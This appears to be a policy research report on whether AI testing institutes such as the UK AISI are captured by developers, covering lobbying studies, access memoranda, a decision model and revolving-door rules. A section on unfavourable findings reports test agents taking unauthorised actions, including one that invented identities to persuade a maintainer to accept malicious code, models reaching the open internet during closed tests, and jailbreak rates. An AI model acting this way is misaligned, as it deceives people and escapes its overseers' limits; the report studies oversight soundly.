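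Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them and need money to take part. The second is more benign, but it can still mislead an official who doesn't know about the grant and takes the comment as independent support.

Some individual cases fit the first explanation. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch filed comments that repeated the utility's lobbying material word for word, and the state commission cited them when it cut its energy-saving goals by 90 percent. The NAACP's St. Louis branch lost its funding from Peabody Coal after criticising coal to the EPA, and according to the NAACP, the company explained that it gave money only to its friends.

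The study covers only grants from company foundations, because direct gifts from companies leave no comparable record. That gap would be serious in AI, because a developer can give a university laboratory free computing power or early access to a model, and neither would appear in a foundation's tax return.

### What matching text can show

The first problem with matching text is that agencies often discuss a comment in order to reject it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, especially from well-resourced groups, to protect themselves in court. Bertrand and colleagues measured similarity to this kind of discussion, so their result shows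 that the company got the agency's attention, but not necessarily that the agency did what the company wanted.

Even when a rule changes in the way one commenter wanted, many others may have asked for the same change. Wells Fargo objected that a proposed limit on banks' speculative trading seemed to require checks on every transaction. The regulators changed the wording, explaining that "a number of commenters" had raised the point. A nonprofit that had recently received money from Wells Fargo had also complained that the rule was too complex. Nobody could tell from the final text whose letter had mattered most.

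Two documents can also match because both borrow from a third, such as the statute or the agency's own draft. Or the agency may have influenced the company, which learned the agency's preferred wording in a meeting and repeated it in a comment.

Better evidence of influence would be a dated draft, a request from the company and a later draft with the change the company wanted. A mistake copied from the company would also help, because two people can reach the same sound argument independently but are unlikely to invent the same wrong figure. None of this would show that the change harmed the public, which Carpenter and Moss also require as proof of capture.

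### Two supervisors for the same bank

Researchers can learn what companies asked for from comments and contacts. To find out whether an overseer is lenient, they need to know what a different overseer would have decided about the same company. American bank supervision provides this comparison.

State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. After each examination, they rate the bank from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used these ratings to compare the two sets of supervisors.

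It would not have been enough to compare the average state rating with the average federal one, because the two might oversee different kinds of banks. A lenient supervisor might even attract weak banks and so end up giving worse ratings than a strict one. Comparing ratings of the same bank solves that problem but leaves another, since a bank's health changes between examinations. The difference between two ratings therefore has two parts:

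difference in ratings = difference in the bank's health + difference in strictness

The law fixes the rotation in advance, so neither the bank nor the supervisors can choose who comes in a bad year. If federal examiners came only when a bank was in trouble, they would look stricter than the states even if they applied the same standards. Under the fixed rotation, the two sets of supervisors should see banks in about the same average health over many banks and many turns. The part of the difference that comes from the banks' health then averages out to roughly zero, leaving the difference in strictness.

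Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The federal supervisors could have been too harsh, but banks were more likely to get into severe trouble later where state supervisors had been more lenient, which suggests that at least some of the leniency was a mistake.

The researchers found the leniency easier to measure than to explain. In January 2012 they wrote that capture by the industry and the characteristics of the supervisors' staff could explain some of the differences. By April 2013, they found no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as a reason. They now thought the reasons were state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and differences in staff and budgets between the two sides. A state official who spares a bank because a small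 town depends on its loans may be making a bad decision, but the bank may have done nothing to cause it.

Like Kempf's comparison of rating analysts, the rotation can't reveal leniency that everyone shares.

No AI testing bodies rotate in this way, but two institutes could take turns leading the tests of each developer's models. They could also compare their results on open models to see how far their methods differ. If those results matched but one institute kept finding less danger in a particular developer's closed models, the cause would probably be its access to those models or its relationship with the developer. Records of each institute's access could help show which.

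### Public comments on AI

Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 US federal agencies. After removing short comments, mass mailings and some other material, they had 2,664 comments left. They then used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited.

Researchers looked for signs that companies were flooding agencies with technical material, as Wagner describes, but the results didn't fit that description well. For comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

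Businesses also did not cite their own work unusually often. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made 55 percent of all such citations. But when businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

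This is useful evidence against one route to capture, but only for public comments. A developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and officials would find those facts the hardest to check. "Business" here also includes any company that commented on AI, from a bank to a hospital supplier, so the averages may not describe frontier developers. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the citations influenced anyone, because many of the 40 proposals and requests had not led to a regulation.

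### News stories and the European code

Birhane and colleagues looked at a broader range of corporate influence. They drew on earlier research and media reports to list 27 patterns of influence in five categories. They checked the list against 25 news articles, then used it to code 75 more from Reuters. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of the patterns in the 100 articles.

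The list is a good guide to where an investigator might look. The count is harder to use because it depends on what journalists chose to report while companies were lobbying in public. It would miss a quiet meeting with a test team, but a chief executive's speech about red tape could appear in several stories. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The University of Edinburgh's summary also quotes a caution against drawing a causal link between attempts at capture and the loss of citizens' influence.

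One of Birhane and colleagues' examples is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. They write that the code became weaker at each stage of drafting, until its protections for human rights were optional. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and invited developers to separate workshops with them. Other participants contributed through plenary sessions, working groups and written comments. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that the workshops gave large developers privileged access.

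The workshops gave developers an extra opportunity to influence the text, but they were also useful to the drafters, who needed to know whether developers could comply with the code. The episode is promising for research because the drafters published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. A researcher with full minutes and the companies' written submissions could check whether a provision changed just after developers objected to it, and whether anyone else had asked for the same change. Without those records, the developers' access is consistent with their having weakened the code but doesn't establish that they did. Meta's refusal to sign the final code shows that one large developer still disliked it, but the code could have been stricter without the workshops.

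### Indicators for an institute

An institute could keep four kinds of records that would make leniency easier to spot. Signs of leniency in each kind also have an innocent explanation, which an investigator would need to rule out.

| Indicator | What to record | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other testers | Results for the same version of a model | The institute repeatedly finds less danger | The other testers had more time or better access |
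| Confidential and published severity | The grade of each finding in both reports | The public grade is lower | The developer repaired the flaw |
| Edits the developer requests | Each request, the reason and the outcome | Conclusions soften without new evidence | The draft contained a mistake |
| Delay before publication | Days from the end of testing to publication | Harsh reports take longer than mild ones | Serious flaws take longer to repair |

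To compare severity, the institute has to separate how dangerous a flaw is from how to exploit it. It may have good reason to keep the method secret, but it can usually say that the flaw was serious. If the institute calls a flaw "critical" in private and "an area for improvement" in public, security concerns alone don't explain the difference.

Requests for edits need careful sorting, because correcting the name of a model is different from asking testers to delete the word "routinely". Two people who don't know which developer made the request could classify each one as a factual correction, a security concern or a change to the conclusion. The institute should publish how often they agreed, given the trouble Wagner and colleagues had with their coders. It should also log requests made by phone or through a minister's office, or developers will learn to use those channels.

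Capture can occur even when a developer requests few changes, because evaluators who know what the developer dislikes may leave it out of the first draft.

Delay can be similarly misleading if the institute counts only published reports. If it released nine mild reports within a month and never released a harsh tenth, the average delay would look short. The tenth report should stay in the figures, with its delay still growing, until the institute publishes it or gives a reason for keeping it secret.

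### An invented example of a false alarm

Imagine an institute that reports 20 findings about developer A and 20 about developer B. The public report gives a lower severity grade than the confidential one for eight of A's findings and two of B's:

A: 8 ÷ 20 = 40 percent

B: 2 ÷ 20 = 10 percent

The institute also takes 50 days to publish its reports on A and only 20 to publish those on B. It seems to be protecting A. Chance is a possible but weak explanation. If the institute had treated both developers alike, ten lowered grades would be split at least this unevenly only about 6 percent of the time.

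The files show that A delivered its models six weeks before launch and repaired six of the flaws. The institute tested the repairs, found that they worked and lowered the grades. B delivered its models three days before launch and repaired nothing in time. Apart from those six flaws, each developer had two grades lowered without a new test. The retesting took a month, which explains A's longer delay. A's extra lowered grades and longer delay both resulted from its repairs, so the delay was not separate evidence of capture, and the two warning signs made the more careful developer look worse.

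An institute could avoid this mistake by publishing the original grade, the grade after any repair and the reason for the change. An investigator could then concentrate on the four grades that fell without a new test. A record that a developer had asked for one of those changes and that an evaluator had objected in writing would be far better evidence of capture than the percentages.

False alarms also multiply as an institute tracks more figures. Four indicators for each of five developers make 20 comparisons. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

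1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The institute should therefore decide in advance how large a gap will prompt it to review the files.

The comparison can also miss a real problem. If the evaluators had softened the confidential report on A before anyone graded it, the two reports would have matched and the comparison would have shown nothing wrong. Another tester's results for the same model might still have exposed the problem, provided that tester was not also hoping to please A.

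## How control of model access gives developers leverage

An institute can have a reason to please a developer even if nobody on its staff wants a job there. It hopes to test the developer's next model, and the developer might refuse access after a harsh report about the current one.

### What the published agreements promise

The UK government has published a memorandum of understanding with each of three leading developers. In 2025, it published *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. The American centre made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* summarises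 them.

| Agreement | Promise about access to models | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| US centre with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after public release | Not in the announcement |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Nothing specific; research with AISI on capabilities and security risks will continue | None given |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Nothing specific; cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | None given |
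| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months |

None of these agreements is legally binding. Each British memorandum includes a sentence to that effect, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the American ones the same way. The promises are also vague. The Google DeepMind memorandum doesn't define "priority", so the company could hand over a model two months or two days before launch and keep its promise either way.

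Developers give the government early access to their models and in return get free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies can't legally find out for themselves. But the British memoranda cover much more than testing. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres, and Google DeepMind will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments. All three memoranda contain assurances about future government contracts that should reassure rival suppliers. The assurances do less to protect AISI's testers, who work for the department that signed the deals. A minister who has just announced a partnership with a company is unlikely to welcome a damaging report on its model.

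No published memorandum specifies which version of a model the developer must share. In April 2026 AISI tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. A month later AISI tested a version saved later in the model's development. This version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but luck is less likely to explain the second result. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which the public gets a different version from the one tested.

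The memoranda don't specify how long testers get either. Automated tests can fit into a short window, and AISI once completed 122 test runs in four days. Human experts who look for ways around a model's safeguards need more time as the safeguards improve. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI's experts once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. By late 2025 they needed several hours for some models. Testers then have to check whether the developer's fix works, and they probably drop this check first when time runs short.

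Testers' access to models has varied a lot. In 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, they could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers, with no view of its training data. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI says this access included versions of its models with guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. No published term entitles AISI to any of this, so a developer could withdraw it without breaching its memorandum.

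The published documents don't describe what happens after AISI sends its findings to the developer, including whether the developer sees a draft of a public report, how long it has to comment, whether it can require deletions, and who decides whether to publish.

The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months, but either side can end it at any time without notice or penalty. A developer could also put pressure on an institute without ending the agreement, by delivering the next model late, sending an older version or showing less of its safeguards.

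Any detailed written terms for testing are probably in unpublished documents. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda both refer to existing partnerships with the AI Security Institute, which also has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. All three published memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements. An institute could therefore have a legal duty to keep a company's secrets even if the company had no legal duty to share anything. Publishing the confidentiality terms, even with technical details removed, would show whether this is the case.

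### Promises made at Bletchley Park

Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily promised to let AISI test their latest models before release. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a risk, neither of which the promises had settled. In May, the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that three of the four leading developers had still not given AISI the access it had requested.

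AISI could still test publicly available models. It used them for its first technical results, which its *Fourth progress report* announced that May. AISI found every model it tested easy to jailbreak, but it identified the models only by colour.

Access improved after the American agreements of August 2024. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the critical result on its safeguards described earlier, and in December they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. A year later they were still working together, and developers were giving them deeper access to safeguards. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests,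 according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Narayan was more forthcoming in July and told Parliament that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the minister defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law. The defence was reasonable at that point, because AISI had gone from testing products already on the market to examining unreleased models from the three leading developers in two years, without compulsion.

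### The White House request

Until 2026, developers mostly decided who could access their models. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model only to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who would receive their most capable models. The White House called this arrangement voluntary, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that people familiar with it disagreed.

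On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without first giving AISI access. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this the first time AISI had missed a major model before launch, which is hard to reconcile with the failures of 2024. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

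The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The office wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. Stan reports a senior official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict this, unless American testers had already finished with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

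On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The usual figure of 17 days without access is counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, but Mythos 5.1 had launched 40 days before the reversal. According to The Straits Times, the reversal allowed American developers to share their models with AISI but did not require them to.

AISI therefore depends on two parties, and the second may care about matters unrelated to testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that light, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. AISI can't fix either problem by softening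 its reports.

A developer could also lobby its own government for a rule that keeps out a strict foreign examiner, then say it is only following the rule. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI did this. When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, as quickly as possible.

The British government's public response was mild. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision on Mythos 5.1 had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI. But a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Officials who wanted access to a developer's model kept their complaints quiet, but this is only weak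 evidence of leverage, because governments are often polite in public about things they object to in private.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule can show when an institute that cares about the public might still keep a damaging finding to itself. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that publishing the finding would bring a benefit of B now, but would add a probability p of losing all future access to the developer's models. Access is worth V a year. The institute values next year's access at a fraction d of this year's, the following year's at d², and so on. All future access is then worth:

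V × (d + d² + d³ + …) = V × d ÷ (1 − d)

The institute stays silent if the benefit of publishing is smaller than the expected loss:

B < p × d × V ÷ (1 − d)

With V = 1 and d = 0.9, future access is worth 9. If B is 5 and p is 0.6, the expected loss is 5.4, which is more than B, so the institute stays silent. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 and it publishes. With these values, the institute publishes as long as p is below 5 ÷ 9, or about 56 percent.

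Nobody in this example is corrupt, and silence may even be right. If continued access is worth 9 to the public, an institute that gives up a benefit of 5 to avoid a 60 percent risk of losing access has chosen sensibly. But the institute decides in private, and the people judging what access is worth to the public also need it for their own work. They can easily overestimate both its value (V) and the risk of losing it (p).

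The result depends most on the assumption that the developer leaves for good. If it stayed away for only a year, the expected loss at p = 0.6 would fall from 5.4 to 0.54, and the institute should publish. With B at 5, silence would be the better choice only if the developer stayed away for about 25 years or more. An AI company may not last that long, and it is even less likely to keep refusing to work with the institute for that long.

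Access could also end for political reasons. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of ending each year whatever the institute publishes. Next year's access is then worth 0.45, all future access is worth about 0.82, and the expected loss at p = 0.6 is 0.49. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". If that is right, AISI has less to lose by being blunt now. Officials might instead become more careful with a privilege they had just seen disappear.

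These objections make silence about serious dangers look unlikely, but smaller findings can still be suppressed. If publishing a flaw is worth 0.5 to the public, the institute keeps it secret even if the developer would leave for only a year, because 0.5 is less than 0.54. Private reporting makes this more likely. If the institute tells the developer about a flaw and the developer fixes it, the public already has most of the benefit, and B is only what publication would add. That might be a warning to customers, or evidence for legislators that the company keeps making the same mistake. Leverage will therefore probably suppress mainly moderate findings that the developer can fix quietly, and alarming ones will still be published.

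### What a developer loses by leaving

The rule treats p as given, but the developer chooses whether to punish a critical report, and if it does, it loses the testers' help. In 2025, for example, the American centre found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was working on. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

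A developer that shuts out an institute also strengthens the case for a law requiring it to give the institute access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British AI safety. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. After the Mythos 5.1 decision, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex similarly complained that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth".

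Competition makes it more awkward for a single developer to withdraw. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office could point out that OpenAI had just submitted its most powerful model. A company that presents itself as careful doesn't want to be the only one not taking part. But if all the leading developers withdrew together, no single company would stand out, and the White House request led to something close to this.

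Companies are deterred from withdrawing access only if people would notice, and often people can't. The government refuses to give a running commentary, so outsiders who hear nothing about a model don't know whether AISI tested it. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper's sources. Partial withdrawal is even harder to notice. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not have Mythos 5.1. A report that ENISA was testing an Anthropic model would have been accurate without revealing that the agency was one version behind.

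After each major launch, an institute could publish whether it had access to the final version of the model, for how many days, and how much of the safeguards it could see. This would reveal nothing about the model's weaknesses. It would reduce the developer's leverage, because the public could see when access had been withdrawn or cut, for example from three weeks to three days.

### Unfavourable findings

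Institutes have published a fair amount that embarrasses developers, which suggests that fear of losing access does not determine what they publish. However, some of this material harmed the developers less than it appears to have.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. According to CIR Magazine, the safeguards on every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies. The findings reflect badly on the industry, but because the criticism applies to every company, it gives no single one much reason to retaliate.

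In April and May 2026, AISI published test results that named Mythos and its developer, Anthropic, and showed that the model could carry out a long cyberattack without help. The results supported Anthropic's earlier statement that Mythos was too powerful for general release. Findings about dangerous abilities often do the developer little harm, because such abilities are also impressive. Findings about weak safeguards or disobedient behaviour are a better test of an institute's independence.

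AISI published such a finding in August 2026. Between 25 and 28 July it had run cybersecurity tests on agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

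eWeek points out that these were not normal conditions, since AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cybersecurity filters. Even so, AISI named both models and published within about a week of the last test. It called the episode "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). This is the best evidence that AISI will embarrass the companies it depends on.

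This is imperfect evidence. The agents had approached real people, who might have gone public themselves, so AISI may not have been able to stay silent. The incident also reflected on AISI's own precautions, and AISI changed its test procedures afterwards. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident of its own on 21 July, which made the news less damaging to any one company. In the decision rule, B was large and p was probably small, so even an institute that was timid about lesser findings would have published this one.

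The US centre could criticise DeepSeek without risking its access to the company's models, because DeepSeek publishes their weights. In September 2025 the centre reported that a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The gap may be entirely real, but the centre's willingness to publish it doesn't show how it would treat an equally bad result for a company whose next model it needed to access.

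On present evidence, White House policy explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI better than reprisal does. Anthropic withheld the model four weeks after AISI's August report, in which Mythos 5 had accounted for most of the problems, while OpenAI, which came out of the report better, went on sharing. That pattern fits a reprisal, but the American restrictions on Anthropic's models had begun in June, before the tests. Anthropic also published its own review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, which it would be less likely to do if it were punishing AISI for similar disclosures. The two companies' models may also have raised different security concerns in Washington, because Mythos 5.1 was a restricted model with relaxed safeguards and GPT-6 Astra was about to go on public sale.

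AISI's staff may still have concluded that the August report was the reason they didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. That belief could make them more cautious next time, even if it was wrong. The decision rule uses the institute's estimate of p, which a coincidence can raise as effectively as a threat.

### Restraint or agreement

AISI may publish a mild report because it agrees with the developer or because it held back to protect its access to the developer's models. The published text could be the same either way, so an investigator needs evidence of how AISI decided what to publish.

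Changes in a developer's leverage would help an investigator tell whether an institute agrees with the developer or is holding back criticism. An institute that agrees should be equally frank whether or not it needs something from the company. One that is holding back should write milder reports when its access is most at risk and blunter ones when it has little to lose. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain will expire around December 2028. Mild reports in the preceding months, followed by criticism of the same flaws after renewal, would suggest restraint. The same would be true if an institute suddenly published many old findings about a company that had just cut off its access. One renewal or dispute is a small sample. The models also change in the meantime, so the investigator would have to compare reports on flaws of similar severity.

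The institute's own files would be more persuasive. Testers could record whether they would publish each finding, and why, before anyone consults the officials who negotiate access. If the institute later decides against publication, the file should give a new reason. It would be evidence of agreement if the developer had repaired the flaw and the institute had confirmed the repair, or if new data had changed the testers' minds. A note such as "This is a bad moment in the relationship" would be direct evidence of restraint. The institute would also need to keep findings that never reached a draft report, since moderate findings are the most likely to be lost.

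An institute could go further by having one group negotiate access and another, which did not know how the negotiations were going, decide on publication. This would be difficult in an organisation of AISI's size, where everyone would hear if a developer such as Anthropic stopped returning calls. A small outside panel could decide on publication in disputed cases, provided its members had clearance to see the findings.

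Proof that an institute held back criticism would not by itself establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because they also require deliberate action by the industry. An institute can stay silent for fear of losing access even when no developer has threatened it. A message from a company linking a report's wording to the next model's delivery date would be evidence of deliberate action. The absence of such a message would prove little, though, because a developer has no need to send one if its examiners already worry about access.

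## Cooling-off periods and other conflict-of-interest rules

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with the personal interests of an institute's staff: the job an evaluator hopes to get, the company they came from, and the shares they still own. The rules can't stop staff from worrying about the institute's access to models.

Governments can limit conflicts of interest with several kinds of rules. A job ban stops former officials from working for certain employers, either permanently or for a set period. A contact ban lets them take the job but stops them from lobbying their old office. Recusal keeps serving officials out of decisions in which they have a stake, and a shareholding rule can make them sell shares that create a conflict. People often call both job bans and contact bans "cooling-off periods", but a contact ban restricts AI evaluators much less than a job ban does, because developers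 mostly hire them for technical work.

### American law

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, or section 207, leaves most federal employees free to join any company the day after they resign, but limits their contact with the government on that company's behalf. Former officials may never try to influence the government about a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation of a named company, if they worked on it personally and substantially. If the matter was merely under their responsibility during their last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior staff may not lobby their former agency about anything for one year.

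A few groups of federal officials are barred from taking certain jobs after leaving government. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) lists procurement officials and bank examiners. For example, a senior examiner with lead responsibility for a bank must wait a year before working for it. Section 207 has no equivalent restriction for AI testers.

Section 207 also restricts former testers less than it appears to. The lifetime ban probably covers a test of a particular model, but the developer's next model would be a new matter, so a former tester could immediately argue the company's case on it. The section also exempts communications that only supply scientific or technical information, if they are made under a procedure the agency accepts. Much of what a developer wants to tell an institute is information of this kind.

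The one-year ban won't apply to many testers because it depends on pay. The threshold is 86.5 percent of the salary for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees, or $172,400 in 2021. Bonuses and local supplements don't count, so the top of the ordinary federal pay scale is more than $20,000 below the threshold. People on assignment from private companies under a federal exchange scheme face the ban whatever they earn.

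The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), or section 208, applies while officials are still in office. Under section 208, officials commit a crime if they work on a specific matter in which they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest. The rule also covers matters in which a company has a financial interest if the official is negotiating with it about a job. Darleen Druyun's talks with Boeing were the kind of conduct it forbids. Officials can comply by stepping aside, selling the investment or getting a written waiver in advance.

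The law sets no minimum holding, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208*, though regulations exempt some small holdings. The office's exemptions for securities cover only publicly traded ones, so even a few shares in a privately held developer could disqualify a tester. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* had listed two for the 2026 fiscal year by August. This may be because officials obey the law or because prosecutors seldom learn of violations.

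### British and European rules

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former British ministers and senior officials on new jobs. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The government then abolished it, giving the cases of former ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and those of the most senior officials to the Civil Service Commission. Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). The department that signs partnerships with developers may therefore also decide whether its testers can work for those developers.

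The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave and to other staff normally for one year. The rules cover people on fixed-term contracts. Staff below the top grades must apply for approval only if certain conditions hold, such as official dealings with the new employer in their last two years or access to its competitors' commercial secrets. An AISI evaluator who has tested models from several developers would probably meet both of these conditions. The department can approve the job, ban lobbying, restrict the work or impose a waiting period, but no condition can last more than two years from the last day of paid service.

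Two features weaken these rules for AI. First, departments publish outcomes only for senior staff, so outsiders would not learn how a department handled a more junior evaluator's case. Second, under the Cabinet Office's guidance on the same rules (2025), a return to a former profession counts as a reason for less concern. That is sensible for a doctor going back to a hospital, but it also favours someone who left Google DeepMind, tested its models for two years and wants to return, which is the kind of move that most needs checking.

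The European Union's staff regulations, which cover the AI Office, require officials to report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the last three years and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job is treated as approved. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for. Serving officials may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They also may not keep shares in companies that deal with their institution if those shares could impair their independence.

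The table shows how the three systems would treat an evaluator below senior rank who leaves to join a developer whose models they tested.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the job | Allowed at once | Needs the department's approval, normally for one year | Evaluator must report it for two years; the institution can forbid it |
| Lobbying the old office | Lifetime ban, but only on specific matters the evaluator worked on | The department can ban it | The institution can restrict it |
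| Who decides | The law sets the limits; prosecutors enforce them | The department | The institution |

### Moving inspectors around

Rotation limits how long an official deals with the same company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every working nuclear power plant. These inspectors spend their days among the plant's staff and often live nearby, so the commission has long limited a posting at one site to seven years to protect their objectivity. The limit also replaces experienced inspectors with new ones who need time to learn the plant, and it may force families to move.

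It is hard to measure how much leniency the seven-year limit prevents, because it applies to every plant and leaves no comparison group. Seven years also seems long, given that one person David Beim interviewed at the New York Fed saw capture set in within three weeks. Rotation can keep a friendship from lasting a decade, but it does little to change an outlook that the whole office shares.

Rotation would be cheaper for an AI institute because evaluators would not have to relocate. The institute could change the lead evaluator for each developer after two or three major models and keep one experienced colleague on the team for continuity. With only three leading developers, though, an evaluator would soon have worked with all of them. Rotation would then weaken personal ties, but each developer would be just as likely to hire the evaluator later.

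### Salaries just below the line

The pay threshold in section 207 gave economists an unusual way to study officials still in office. If officials want to protect their prospects for jobs outside government, some should keep their pay just below the level that triggers the one-year ban. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for such officials in about 22 million federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, each covering one employee for one year.

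For each agency, they fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of salaries, leaving out those near the threshold, to estimate how many people should have earned each amount. They also allowed for the clusters that form at the top of each pay grade. If the curve predicts 100 people just above the threshold and the payroll has 51, about 49 have apparently kept their pay below it.

Of the 166 agencies large enough to include, 33 had a significant cluster of salaries just below the threshold that triggers the ban. In those 33 agencies, about 49 percent of the relevant staff seemed to be avoiding the ban, giving up an average of $6,400 a year in pay. These agencies tended to have broad powers and to attract lobbying from industries that pay well.

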